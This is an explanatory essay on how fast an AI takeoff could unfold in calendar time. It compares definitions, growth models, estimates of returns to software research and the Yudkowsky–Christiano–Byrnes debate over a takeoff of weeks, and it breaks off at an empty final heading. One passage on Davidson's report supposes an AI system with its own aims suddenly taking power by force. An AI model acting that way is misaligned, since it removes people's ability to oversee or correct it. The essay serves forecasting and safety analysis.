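# How fast an AI takeoff could run in calendar time, and whether people could respond

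## What does it mean to measure an AI takeoff in calendar time?

An artificial intelligence (AI) takeoff is the transition from AI that roughly matches people at AI research to AI that far surpasses them. Nobody has seen a complete takeoff, and published timescales range from minutes to centuries. The length matters because people need months or years to pass laws, set up inspections and negotiate agreements, so a safeguard that takes two years to build would come too late in a one-year takeoff.

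In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, since that is an intellectual activity too. The machines it designed would be even better designers, and people would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Writers today call the end product superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

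### How AI could speed up its own development

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems that can do research add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems, which add to it again. The loop is weak at first, when AI does little of the research. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a coding assistant that does 1% of the work of creating a new AI. Later systems might do 2%, 5% or 50% of the work, and one that can do anything people do could do all of it. The first assistant would save only 1% of the labour even if it worked instantly, while any improvement to a system that does all the work speeds up the whole job.

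Recursive self-improvement is the general name for AI helping to build better AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) uses the term for everything from laboratories where people still do almost all the work to laboratories where AI does all of it. It also includes loops whose gains soon fade, so recursive self-improvement can be under way without an intelligence explosion.

Much of the argument about speed concerns software. An improved program can be used for research almost at once, while more chips depend on factories that take years to build. In a software intelligence explosion, progress would accelerate through better algorithms and data alone, on a fixed stock of chips.

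Calendar time is ordinary time as people experience it, and the amount of thinking done in a given period can vary greatly. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) describes a scenario in which thirty AI researchers replace each human one, and each thinks thirty times as fast as a person. Each would do two and a half years of thinking in a calendar month, but a three-month training run would still take three months unless they found a way to shorten it. Ord calls the calendar time that one full turn of the loop takes the generation time.

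### Where the clock starts and stops

Measuring a takeoff in calendar time requires defining when it starts and ends. The best-known scale, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, measures the time from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days. The scale doesn't cover lengths between days and months, such as three weeks.

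Other writers use the same words for different lengths of time. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, call a takeoff fast if it takes months, weeks or days. The textbook chapter *Takeoff* calls a takeoff slow if it takes months or years. A six-month takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's definition, fast by Cotton-Barratt and Ord's, and slow by the textbook's, so two people who expect the same takeoff can disagree about whether it will be "fast". Cotton-Barratt and Ord also define the end of a takeoff in two ways, as the point when AI far exceeds people in almost all areas or the point when AI does almost all economically productive work. AI could reach the first point years before the second.

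The length of a takeoff can depend on the start and end points chosen, even within one person's forecast. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, simulated investment, chip design and software research together. He measured the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. The median was about three years, but a tenth of the runs took less than ten months and a tenth took more than twelve years. Davidson's best guess was that it would take less than a year to get from AI that does all those tasks as well as a professional to superintelligence. The 20% starting point is a judgement call. Davidson thought 5% was too low, because one success such as automated driving could account for it, and 50% was too high, because AI might already have transformed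 the world by then.

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before the first time it doubles within one year. This test doesn't require defining human-level AI or superintelligence. Even a slow takeoff would be extraordinary, since doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, and world output has recently taken about two decades to double. The test shows whether very rapid growth gives some warning of even faster growth, but it doesn't measure how long a takeoff lasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, found two past periods in which output doubled without an earlier doubling over four times as many years. One was between 4000 and 3000 BC, and the other, which is less certain, was between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. If estimates of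 output that far back can be trusted, a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would be rare but not unprecedented.

More recent work often measures a takeoff from the point when AI can do all of AI research. Forethought's researchers do this too, but they estimate how much progress would fit into one year instead of how long it would take to reach superintelligence, so they don't have to define superintelligence. They give about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress at recent rates would fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

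This starting point has a weakness, because full automation may not arrive on any particular day. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) say the handover from human to AI researchers could take anything from months to decades. They measure it from when extra AI labour matters a tenth as much as extra human labour to when it matters nine tenths as much, and they admit that these thresholds are arbitrary too. If the handover lasts years, a good part of the acceleration happens before Forethought's starting point.

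### Soon, fast, sudden and one-sided

How soon a takeoff starts and how long it lasts are separate questions. The essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues for an early start and a gradual takeoff to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks. The two are related, but an earlier start can go with either a faster or a slower takeoff. In Davidson's simulations, if AGI is easier to build, it comes earlier and the takeoff is faster. But Davidson notes in the longer *Takeoff speeds report* that, for a given level of difficulty, a faster takeoff means AGI comes later, because the systems before it did less to help develop it.

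Progress is continuous if abilities improve along a path that people could have extrapolated, and discontinuous if they jump away from it. A continuous takeoff can still be over in months. In an example from Chan and colleagues, which begins with AI doing all AI research, software quality first doubles in 4.5 months, roughly as long as training efficiency has recently taken to double. Each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

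| Doubling | Time it takes | Months since the start | Software quality (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 2 |
| 3rd | 2.6 months | 10.5 | 8 |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 14.0 | 32 |
| 7th | 26 days | 16.0 | 128 |
| 9th | 15 days | 17.2 | 512 |

Progress accelerates without any sudden jump, but after about 17 months it is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and what used to be a year's progress takes about five weeks. The 76% rests on uncertain estimates, and the example leaves out any shortage of chips or data, so it is more useful as an illustration of how progress could accelerate than as a forecast.

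The phrase "doubling time" can be read in two ways. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same estimates, and the smooth version of its model reaches infinity after 19 months if the first doubling takes 4.5 months. If 4.5 months describes only the pace at the starting instant, the first doubling takes 3.94 months, because the pace is already rising, and the model reaches infinity after 16.65 months, more than two months sooner. No real process reaches infinity, so in both cases the model must stop working before the date it gives.

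A takeoff could also leave one project far ahead of the others, or several roughly level. Ord expects recursive self-improvement to widen the gap between a leading AI system and a rival a few months behind, and the table shows why. If two projects follow that same course a little over three months apart, the leader's software is less than twice as good as the rival's in the early months. When the leader finishes its ninth doubling, the rival is just finishing its fifth, so the leader's software is sixteen times as good, even though the gap in calendar time hasn't changed.

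### Abilities and their effects

Capability takeoff is how fast the abilities of the best AI systems rise, and impact takeoff is how fast those abilities change the economy and the world. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson describes how the two speeds could differ. Regulation and safety worries might keep very capable AI out of most workplaces for decades, so that a quick rise in ability has a slow effect. The effect could also be more abrupt than the rise in ability, if people adopt each generation of AI faster than the last. In Davidson's extreme case, rules prevent almost all economic effects of AI until a system with its own aims suddenly takes power by force.

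For this reason, economic statistics give poor warning of a takeoff, and they can also make steady AI growth look sudden. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that AI could advance slowly and still have little effect on total output until just before it becomes most of the economy. For example, if AI starts at 1% of world output and quadruples its production every year while everything else stands still, total output grows by 3% in the first year, 12% in the second, 42% in the third and 118% in the fourth. World output more than doubles in the fourth year with no four-year doubling before it, so the takeoff would count as fast under Christiano's test, even though the AI sector grew at the same rate throughout.

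### Time to respond

Response time is the time people need to notice a change, decide what to do and do it. Outsiders may struggle to notice a change because AI companies use new systems internally first. Chan and colleagues warn that these companies could automate much of their research without anyone else seeing it. It is also not obvious what observers should look for, since Chan and colleagues leave a precise definition of an intelligence explosion to future work. Ord adds that larger jumps between successive released models would take away society's chance to learn from the harm that intermediate systems do.

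Governments can begin deciding before the evidence comes in by writing emergency plans to put into effect when it does, as Chan and colleagues recommend. Acting is often the slowest part, since legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish.

People can respond to a takeoff only after the first clear signal, so the time they need to notice, decide and act should be compared with the time from that signal to the end of the takeoff. They may have less time than that if they lose the power to change course before the takeoff ends.

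In the 17-month example, suppose the first clear signal is three doublings in a row, each quicker than the last. That pattern is complete after ten and a half months. This leaves six and a half months for the whole response, while software improves another 64-fold. If observers trusted the pattern after two doublings, they would have more than nine months.

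## Why do some people expect a takeoff of days or weeks?

In the 17-month example, people who recognised that the doublings were getting shorter would still have months to respond. Some writers expect a takeoff that would leave only days or weeks, and often call it "foom". *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, an essay by a critic of the idea, defines foom as an intelligence explosion in which AI goes from the ability of one person to that of human civilisation within days or hours. The essay replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has argued for this kind of takeoff since at least 2008.

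A takeoff this fast could happen in two ways. AI could improve itself so quickly that each round of improvement takes hours or days. Or researchers could discover a method so much better than existing ones that its first impressive version is already close to superintelligence, and then the takeoff would be sudden even if AI never improved itself. The older arguments rely mostly on self-improvement, while the most detailed recent one, *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes 2025), relies on the discovery of a better method.

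### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an intelligence explosion, but his argument doesn't show how long it would take. Each machine might be only slightly better than the last, or might take years to design and build.

Yudkowsky tried to fill this gap in a 2013 paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He treated intelligence as something an AI can reinvest, as a business reinvests its profits, and asked how much new ability the AI gets back for the ability it puts in. If the returns are high enough, each round of improvement makes a larger one possible. Yudkowsky expected high returns, partly because of his reading of human evolution. According to Byrnes, he also thought that human brains were very inefficient and human institutions even more so, and that AI would therefore soon be far better than people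 at AI research.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano's (2021) debate about takeoff speeds, Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. In a reactor, neutrons split atoms, which releases more neutrons. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons from each split that go on to split another atom. Over 10,000 rounds of splitting, a factor of 1.001 multiplies the number of neutrons by about 22,000, while a factor of 0.999 divides it by about the same amount. A tiny improvement in design can therefore turn a reaction that dies down into one that runs away, and Yudkowsky thinks the same could be true of AI.

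But a chain reaction is quick because its rounds are short. If each round of AI improvement took a month and multiplied the AI's ability by 1.001, that ability would take about 58 years to double. Ability grows whenever that factor is above 1, but a takeoff of days also needs large gains in each round, very short rounds, or both.

Christiano replies that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it. Yudkowsky accepts this but thinks the gap could be a month, or even an hour. He points out that people went from being poor at improving their own mental tools to building AI in about 10,000 years, which is very short on an evolutionary timescale.

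Christiano answers that human researchers are already improving AI, doubling its ability in about a year. If AI's own contribution rises continuously, it has to equal the human contribution before exceeding it, so AI would overtake people while progress was still near the human pace. He sees no reason why AI would overtake them only once it could double its ability in ten seconds.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree less than it seems. Christiano also expects acceleration, giving the example of doubling times that fall from 12 months to 6 and then 3. If that pattern continued, the first three doublings would take 21 months and all the later ones together would take only three more. Both men can therefore expect a final stretch in which AI doubles its ability every few weeks or days, but only Christiano expects a year or two of visible acceleration before it.

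Christiano also argues that if one system could take off in a day, an earlier system could have done it in a month. The earlier system would have existed years before, so it would have been the one to take off. His argument depends on AI's contribution rising continuously. If a discovery raised it from almost nothing to more than the human contribution, there would be no long period in which the two were similar.

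### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom put both possibilities into one formula:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the AI, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the effort that each further unit of improvement takes. The takeoff is fast when optimisation power is high and recalcitrance is low. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) examines Bostrom's reasons for expecting both.

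The formula gives very different results depending on how recalcitrance changes as the AI improves. Suppose the AI does all the design work, and its effort is proportional to its intelligence:

| When intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | Type of growth | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| halves | hyperbolic (reaches infinity at a finite date) | half as long as the last |
| stays the same | exponential | the same as the last |
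| doubles | linear | twice as long as the last |

Bostrom's best-known example uses the first row. He supposes that people working at a constant rate have been doubling an AI's intelligence every 18 months, and that the AI then starts to contribute its own effort. According to Thorstad, intelligence in this example doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

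Those figures follow if people keep working at the same rate and the AI begins by contributing as much as they do. If I is the AI's intelligence and its starting value is 1, then dI/dt = kI(1 + I), where k is (ln 2)/18 per month. The AI takes about 17.7 months to become a hundred times as intelligent, and its intelligence becomes infinite about eight days later. Even in this extreme model, the takeoff lasts a year and a half from the point where the AI matches its designers, and it lasts days only if measured from a much later point, such as the hundredfold increase.

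For a takeoff to take only weeks, the ratio of optimisation power to recalcitrance has to jump. Optimisation power could jump if AI took over its own design all at once, or if a project suddenly got far more money or chips. Bostrom also describes several ways in which recalcitrance could fall. Once the first computer simulation of a human brain worked, its makers might find easy ways to simplify it. An AI that had learned from a small collection of texts could move on to a huge library. In the most extreme case, the AI lacks only one insight, and the whole intelligence explosion happens once a programmer finds it.

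Thorstad accepts that the simulated brain and the AI with a library could improve quickly at first, but sees no reason to think they would reach superintelligence. He considers the single missing insight merely possible, and says Bostrom gives no evidence for it. He also disputes the history behind the hyperbolic example. Bostrom used Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to suggest that constant effort produces steady doublings, but chip companies kept up that pace by spending far more on research. Economists estimate that the industry's research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, which means that recalcitrance was rising.

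Thorstad gives another warning about hyperbolic curves. World population grew at an accelerating rate for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026, but growth slowed instead.

These objections are strong against a model in which improvement keeps getting easier for years. They are weaker against a model with a single steep fall in recalcitrance, because a takeoff of weeks requires improvement to be easy only for the short time between human-level AI and superintelligence. Defenders of that model still need a reason to expect such a fall, and Byrnes tries to give one.

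### A late insight and the chips already built

An overhang is a stock of unused resources that allows a sudden jump once something unlocks it. The argument from overhang assumes that AI already has enough computing power but still needs a new idea, and that companies keep building data centres for other kinds of AI while researchers look for that idea. Whoever finds it could then run many fast copies of the new AI at once, without waiting for factories to make more chips. This overhang would arise without a pause in AI development, although a pause could create one too.

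Yudkowsky describes a team that assembles the parts of a general intelligence much like a human one. The team could make the artificial brain 100 times larger by using 100 times as many chips, and could run some thoughts 10,000 times as fast as a person. At that speed, the AI could do about 27 years of human thinking in a day. Byrnes expects that by the time someone finds the right method, the world will have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of AIs at human ability and human speed.

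The best reply is that the first working version would waste most of this computing power. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues this in a comment under Byrnes's post. He suggests that to match top experts, early versions might need 1,000 times as much computing as a human brain does in a lifetime. If they also took 1,000 times as much to run, chips that could run 200 million efficient copies would run only 200,000 early ones.

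That would still be a very large research staff, so inefficiency shrinks the overhang without removing it. Greenblatt accepts that idle data centres would make it easier to expand quickly. His main argument is that if a wasteful version can do useful research on a huge cluster of chips, a large company will probably build it long before anyone can build an efficient version on a few chips. He expects AI to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer, and by then companies would have used much of the overhang.

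### Chimpanzees, people and the game of Go

Human evolution is the main real-world evidence for a sudden jump in general ability. Chimpanzee and human brains have much in common, and the two species separated recently in evolutionary terms. Yet humans can build nuclear reactors and spacecraft, which evolution never selected them to do. Yudkowsky concludes that a fairly small change to a mind's design can bring large gains in many fields at once, and that AI developers could come across such a change too.

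Christiano replied in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for skill with technology. AI developers do look for general usefulness, so he expects them to find and sell weaker forms of it first. Yudkowsky objects that this shows only that AI might develop differently. In his debate with Christiano, he says the human case still proves that such large jumps are possible, whatever evolution was selecting for.

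Yudkowsky is right that Christiano's reply doesn't rule out a jump. But the evolutionary evidence is about how much ability a change in design can add, not how long that takes. People with brains much like today's took tens of thousands of years to get from stone tools to computers. To make similar progress in weeks, AI would have to learn much faster than human societies did. Byrnes thinks it would, because fast copies could do months or years' worth of human thinking in a day as they read about a field and experiment with it.

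In the game of Go, AI did pass the best people within hours. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself. According to Greenblatt, between hours 15 and 40 of one training run it went from about the level of the world's thousandth-best player to somewhat above the best. Byrnes makes a similar point about its successor, AlphaZero, saying that it took a lot of work to get from nothing to the level of a skilled person, but little more to go far beyond that.

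Greenblatt gives several reasons not to read too much into those 25 hours. Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability. Measuring progress within a single training run can also make it look faster than it is, and the larger final version of AlphaGo Zero seems to have needed more computing to reach the same levels. Greenblatt estimates that going from skilled to strongly superhuman play would take roughly 30 to 300 times as much computing, if developers adapted the program properly to each amount.

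Greenblatt expects general AI to improve more slowly than AI did at Go. He measures progress in standard deviations, which show how far a player is above the average. The climb in Go covers about 5.5 standard deviations, and he expects AI that matches top human experts to gain about 1.2 for each tenfold increase in computing. At that rate, a climb of the same size would take almost 40,000 times as much computing. Go is also unusually well suited to fast learning, because a program can easily play millions of games and knows at once who won. Much scientific research lacks both advantages.

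### Byrnes's brain-like AI

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, gives the fullest recent argument for a very sharp takeoff. He expects it to come from a kind of AI that nobody has built yet, and his argument has five premises:

1. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will never become superintelligent.
2. A different learning method could, and the human brain shows that one exists.
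3. The new method would need very little computing power.
4. Once it did anything impressive, it would be only 0 to 30 person-years of research away from superintelligence.
5. Training a new AI from scratch to adult human level would take perhaps two weeks.

Byrnes concludes that the new kind of AI would go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in zero to two years, so a takeoff of weeks is at the short end of his range. In the most extreme case, a single training run would take the AI from one to the other, perhaps within a week. He starts counting before AI matches people at AI research, so a takeoff measured from that later point would be even shorter.

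Byrnes supports the first premise by noting that language models get most of their ability by imitating human writing. He thinks this makes them good at what people already know and poor at going far beyond it. He bases the second premise on the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. He regards it as a single learning method, repeated in about 100 million similar units, that accounts for most of human intelligence. The brain's whole design has to fit into the human genome, and that design has let people invent farming, science and rockets. From this he infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that researchers haven't found.

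Byrnes guesses that one gaming chip could both train and run an AI with human ability at human speed. He thinks training would take less than a thousandth of the computing OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2022, a limit of about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations. At prices another commenter gave under his post, that much computing would have cost around $13,000 in 2025. Tens of thousands of groups could afford it, and governments would have trouble finding them all.

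The fourth premise shortens the takeoff most. Thirty person-years is two years' work for 15 people, or six months' work for 60. In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario based on language models, the same gain in ability takes millions of person-years of research. Byrnes expects most of the difficulty to come early, because an AI that doesn't imitate people has to reach human understanding by itself. Anything that might keep it from becoming superintelligent would probably have stopped it before that point. Once it understands as much as people do, developers could give it more artificial neurons, run it faster and make many copies that share what they learn.

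This AI would keep learning as it ran, as people do, so it could learn a new subject without its developers retraining it. In Bostrom's formula, recalcitrance would be low all the way from the first impressive result to superintelligence, so the takeoff would be sharp even if research effort didn't rise. Self-improvement could shorten the takeoff further, but Byrnes doesn't rely on it. In a February 2026 interview, he said that a million cooperating copies of a human-level AI, each running a hundred times as fast as a person, would already amount to superintelligence. He still expected the rise from obscurity to take two years at most, and possibly less than one.

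### Would a weaker version come first?

Greenblatt mainly objects that people would build a worse version of Byrnes's AI before the good one. They might combine it with language models, so that it added to existing progress instead of replacing it. He also doubts that a simple core leads to quick development. He says a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet researchers needed many years to get from those ideas to today's systems.

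Byrnes replies that imitation would interfere with the new method, because a system trained to imitate learns to repeat a puzzling statement, whereas a person would ask what it means. He also says a mixture of the two that was no better than a language model wouldn't be evidence against his estimate, which covers only the time after the new method does impressive things that language models can't.

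With that starting point, progress in language models could make Byrnes's takeoff shorter even if the new method develops no faster. As language models improve, a new method has to be better before anyone finds it impressive, so less of the way to superintelligence remains when he starts counting. This could leave people with less warning, since they might ignore a promising method until it overtook systems that were already very good.

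Byrnes challenges his critics to name something that could hold the new method back for years after it becomes impressive but before it becomes superintelligent. The economist Robin Hanson had offered one answer in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. He argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, and that progress comes from many small innovations by different people and organisations. If so, a small team can't get far ahead by finding one big idea. Byrnes says in a footnote that 10,000 separate missing pieces could slow progress, but he thinks the simple core makes this unlikely.

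Another commenter under Byrnes's post suggests an intermediate possibility, that the brain might depend on about 20 important innovations. Evolution works in small steps and usually keeps only useful changes, so each innovation probably helped by itself. Researchers who had found half of them might have an AI that was very expensive to run, or only as capable as an unskilled worker, and might need years to find the rest. A further commenter replies that people who copy a finished design don't have to follow the order in which it developed. Inventors developed the steam engine through a series of cruder working machines, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

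Neuroscience can't yet settle this central disagreement. Byrnes says that nobody knows how the cortex works, so nobody can count the missing pieces or say how useful half of them would be. His estimate of 0 to 30 person-years is a judgement about an unknown design. In 2025, Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 advanced AI chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group had built powerful AI. He gave about a 10% chance of a less extreme event, in which AI suddenly advances by at least two years of ordinary progress before it can do all AI research.

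### What each side expected to see by 2026

In the 2021 debate, Christiano predicted that AI would become useful gradually in many industries. He expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and a large effect on the speed of programming well before any takeover. He also expected investment to grow until no small team could easily get ahead.

Yudkowsky made few predictions about the years before a takeoff. He said he shouldn't be very surprised if coding assistants stagnated for five years, or if they improved massively within two. He expected world output to stay close to its usual trend until the takeoff, because regulation would keep AI out of much of the economy. He said that if AI clearly pushed world growth to 10% a year, that would look much more like Christiano's view. Christiano complained that a theory compatible with so many outcomes shouldn't get credit when events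 surprise people.

Coding assistants have developed much as Christiano expected. In 2021 he considered Codex, OpenAI's early coding system, not yet useful. A series of better models followed, and programmers now give whole tasks to AI. Large companies with huge data centres built these models, whereas in the older foom scenarios a small team surprises the world. Hanson's record is more mixed. Yudkowsky took GPT-3, a 2020 language model that could handle many kinds of text, as evidence against Hanson's expectation that AI would advance one field at a time. But such models have since improved through large investment and many technical advances, which fits Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's.

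Greenblatt judged in 2025 that the growth in investment favoured a slower takeoff by about two to one. Evidence of that strength would lower an undecided person's belief in a sudden takeoff from 50% to 33%, but someone who started at 90% would still be at 82%.

Byrnes mostly excludes the gradual rise of language models from the claim. He expected them to become better, cheaper and more common while the method that mattered, brain-like AI, remained obscure. His rough guess was that this method would arrive in 5 to 25 years. He predicted that in 2026 chatbots would be steadily improving and there would be no sign of brain-like AI. Seeing this provides little support for his view, because we would expect the same if no such method were coming.

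Events can test his first premise more directly. Byrnes said that language models could never start a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. If one did, he would be wrong about their limits. In the 2026 interview, he admitted that, if forced to guess, he would probably have expected language models to achieve less than they had. He still believed that a large group of them, sealed off for thousands of years, couldn't build one new field of knowledge on another as people have done.

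Even if language models do automate AI research, a sharp takeoff could still follow, because they might discover the method Byrnes describes. People would then have had years of steady, visible progress in which to prepare, but they couldn't use it to predict when the discovery would come.

### What a takeoff of weeks would require

A takeoff of weeks needs a sudden start. Either AI's contribution to research must go quickly from small to dominant, or the first impressive version of a new method must already be close to superintelligence. Christiano and Greenblatt direct most of their objections at this requirement.

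A takeoff this fast also has to avoid long retraining. If each better AI needs a three-month training run, six weeks isn't enough time for even one. Byrnes's scenario avoids this problem because training runs take two weeks and the AI keeps learning afterwards.

For a takeoff this fast, the AI must do almost everything with existing chips, because new factories take years to build. An overhang would meet this requirement if the method were efficient enough to use it. The AI must also need few slow experiments, so that it can make most of its progress by thinking, reading and running short computer tests. This was possible in Go, but testing a new drug or chip design usually requires slow experiments.

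These four requirements aren't independent, so we can't simply multiply their probabilities, which would give about 6% if each had an even chance of being met. A method as efficient as the one Byrnes imagines would shorten training, reduce the need for chips and make many experiments quicker. Most of the doubt about his scenario is therefore about whether such a method exists and how suddenly someone would find it.

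## How fast would AI research go if AI did all of it?

Byrnes's takeoff depends on a method that nobody has found yet. The main mathematical models of a takeoff instead assume that AI companies will keep improving their software much as they do now, except that AI will do all the research. Past data are therefore useful, because they show roughly how much a given amount of research has improved software.

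The newest of these models are narrower than Davidson's 2023 simulations. They start when AI has taken over all the research, keep the stock of chips fixed, and calculate how quickly software would improve from then on.

### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues use an equation that economists also apply to other technologies:

dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is software efficiency, E is the amount of research labour, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. The constant c sets the pace at the start. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed. If λ is 0.5, doubling them makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

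The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder improvements become to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

Growth rate of A = c · E^λ ÷ A^β

If β is 1, then once software is twice as efficient, the same researchers improve it at half the percentage rate. A company has to keep adding researchers to keep the rate steady.

With full automation, better software supplies the extra researchers. Chan and colleagues consider two cases. If software improvements make AI cheaper to run, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips each time efficiency doubles. If the improvements make training more efficient, the company gets better researchers instead of more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that this also raises research labour in proportion, but they admit that the assumption is questionable. In both cases E is proportional to A, and the equation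 becomes

dA/dt = c · A^(1+ε), where ε = λ − β

with a new value of c. The growth rate is now proportional to A^ε. If λ is larger than β, ε (epsilon) is positive and every improvement makes the next one come sooner. If they are equal, software improves at a steady percentage rate. If λ is smaller, progress slows down.

Most writers express this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to software research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. For example, if r is 1.39 and software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, research labour has to double every 6.2 months to maintain that pace. AI labour would double whenever software efficiency does, which is faster than required, so the next doubling would come sooner. If r were 0.8, labour would have to double every 3.6 months, and AI labour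 would grow too slowly to maintain the pace.

### From a steady pace to infinity in 17 months

Chan and colleagues put λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, so ε is 0.39 and r is about 1.39. Li and colleagues use the same values and start from a pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months. That is a growth rate g of (ln 2)/4.5, or 0.154 per month. If A is 1 at the start, the solution is

A = (1 − t/T)^(−1/ε), where T = 1/(εg)

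T is the time at which A becomes infinite, and 1/(0.39 × 0.154) gives the 16.65 months mentioned in the first section.

Most of this run would look fairly undramatic. After a year, software would be about 26 times as efficient as at the start, compared with six times if the pace had stayed the same. The time left in the run is always about 4.2 times the length of the next doubling, so doublings would take a week or less only in the last month, after software had become about 2,000 times as efficient as at the start.

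The starting pace matters as much as the acceleration. If automation initially made progress ten times as fast, the run would reach every milestone in a tenth of the time. The first doubling would take 12 days, and the equation would reach infinity after about 1.7 months.

The results also depend heavily on r, as the table shows for several values with β kept at 1.01.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time to infinity from a 4.5-month doubling pace | Time to infinity if the pace first rises tenfold |
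|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 107% | never | never |
| 1.0 | 100% | never | never |
| 1.2 | 87% | 32 months | 3.2 months |
| 1.39 | 76% | 16.65 months | 1.7 months |
| 1.9 | 53% | 7.1 months | 0.7 months |

Chan and colleagues note that r must fall below 1 before the equation reaches infinity, because people have to solve some problems one after another and hardware can run only so fast. Economists have tested such equations mainly on technologies that improve by a few per cent a year, whereas AI software here starts by improving sixfold a year. Li and colleagues describe their figures as illustrations rather than forecasts.

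Real progress would also be less regular than the equation. Li and colleagues studied a version in which discoveries arrive at random times. If each discovery improves software by 1%, the luck averages out, and 90% of runs reach infinity between 15.5 and 17.9 months. If each discovery doubles software efficiency, the range is 9.7 to 31.9 months. In their model, luck affects when the explosion happens, but only r determines whether it happens.

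### The evidence for r

Chan and colleagues took their values from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a 2025 article by Ho and Whitfill for the research group Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three areas of AI are between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% ranges are wide: 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error) and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. The first two ranges include values at which progress would slow down.

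Li and colleagues turned the first of these ranges into a probability distribution, which gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If r is above 1, the median time to infinity is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The longer times come from values of r only slightly above 1, where progress accelerates so slowly that the early doublings take almost as long as today's.

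Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in March 2025 that returns to software research could be high enough for progress to accelerate. In a later Forethought study, Davidson and Houlden built on this work by adjusting the historical estimates for shortages of computing power and for AI researchers becoming more capable as well as more numerous. They put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2 and about a 60% chance that it is above 1. The two studies share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent studies would be.

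All these estimates depend on measuring research labour, which is hard. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each field. Their count leaves out researchers in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped, but a broader count would include people who contributed nothing. They conclude that the existing data are weak and that targeted experiments would do more to settle the question.

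A larger problem is that AI companies bought far more chips during the years that the data cover, so some of the progress that the estimates attribute to research may have needed those extra chips. If so, r would be lower than estimated when the stock of chips is fixed. Other omissions make the estimates too low. Most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools. Better AI might also have ideas that no number of weaker AIs could have had, in which case research labour would grow faster than A.

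The λ of 1.40 is strangely high. It means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, yet Chan and colleagues mention that researchers may duplicate each other's efforts, which should push λ below 1. They don't explain why it is so high. A likely reason is that the number of authors grew more slowly than other drivers of progress, including computing power. If the calculation credits all the progress to the authors, it overstates how much adding an author helps.

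Calendar time depends on ε as well as r, because r determines only whether progress accelerates, while ε determines how quickly. When software and labour both grow steadily, we can estimate the ratio of λ to β from the data, but not the size of either. If both were half as large as Chan and colleagues assume, r would still be 1.39, but the model would take 33 months to reach infinity instead of 17.

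### The first jump in speed

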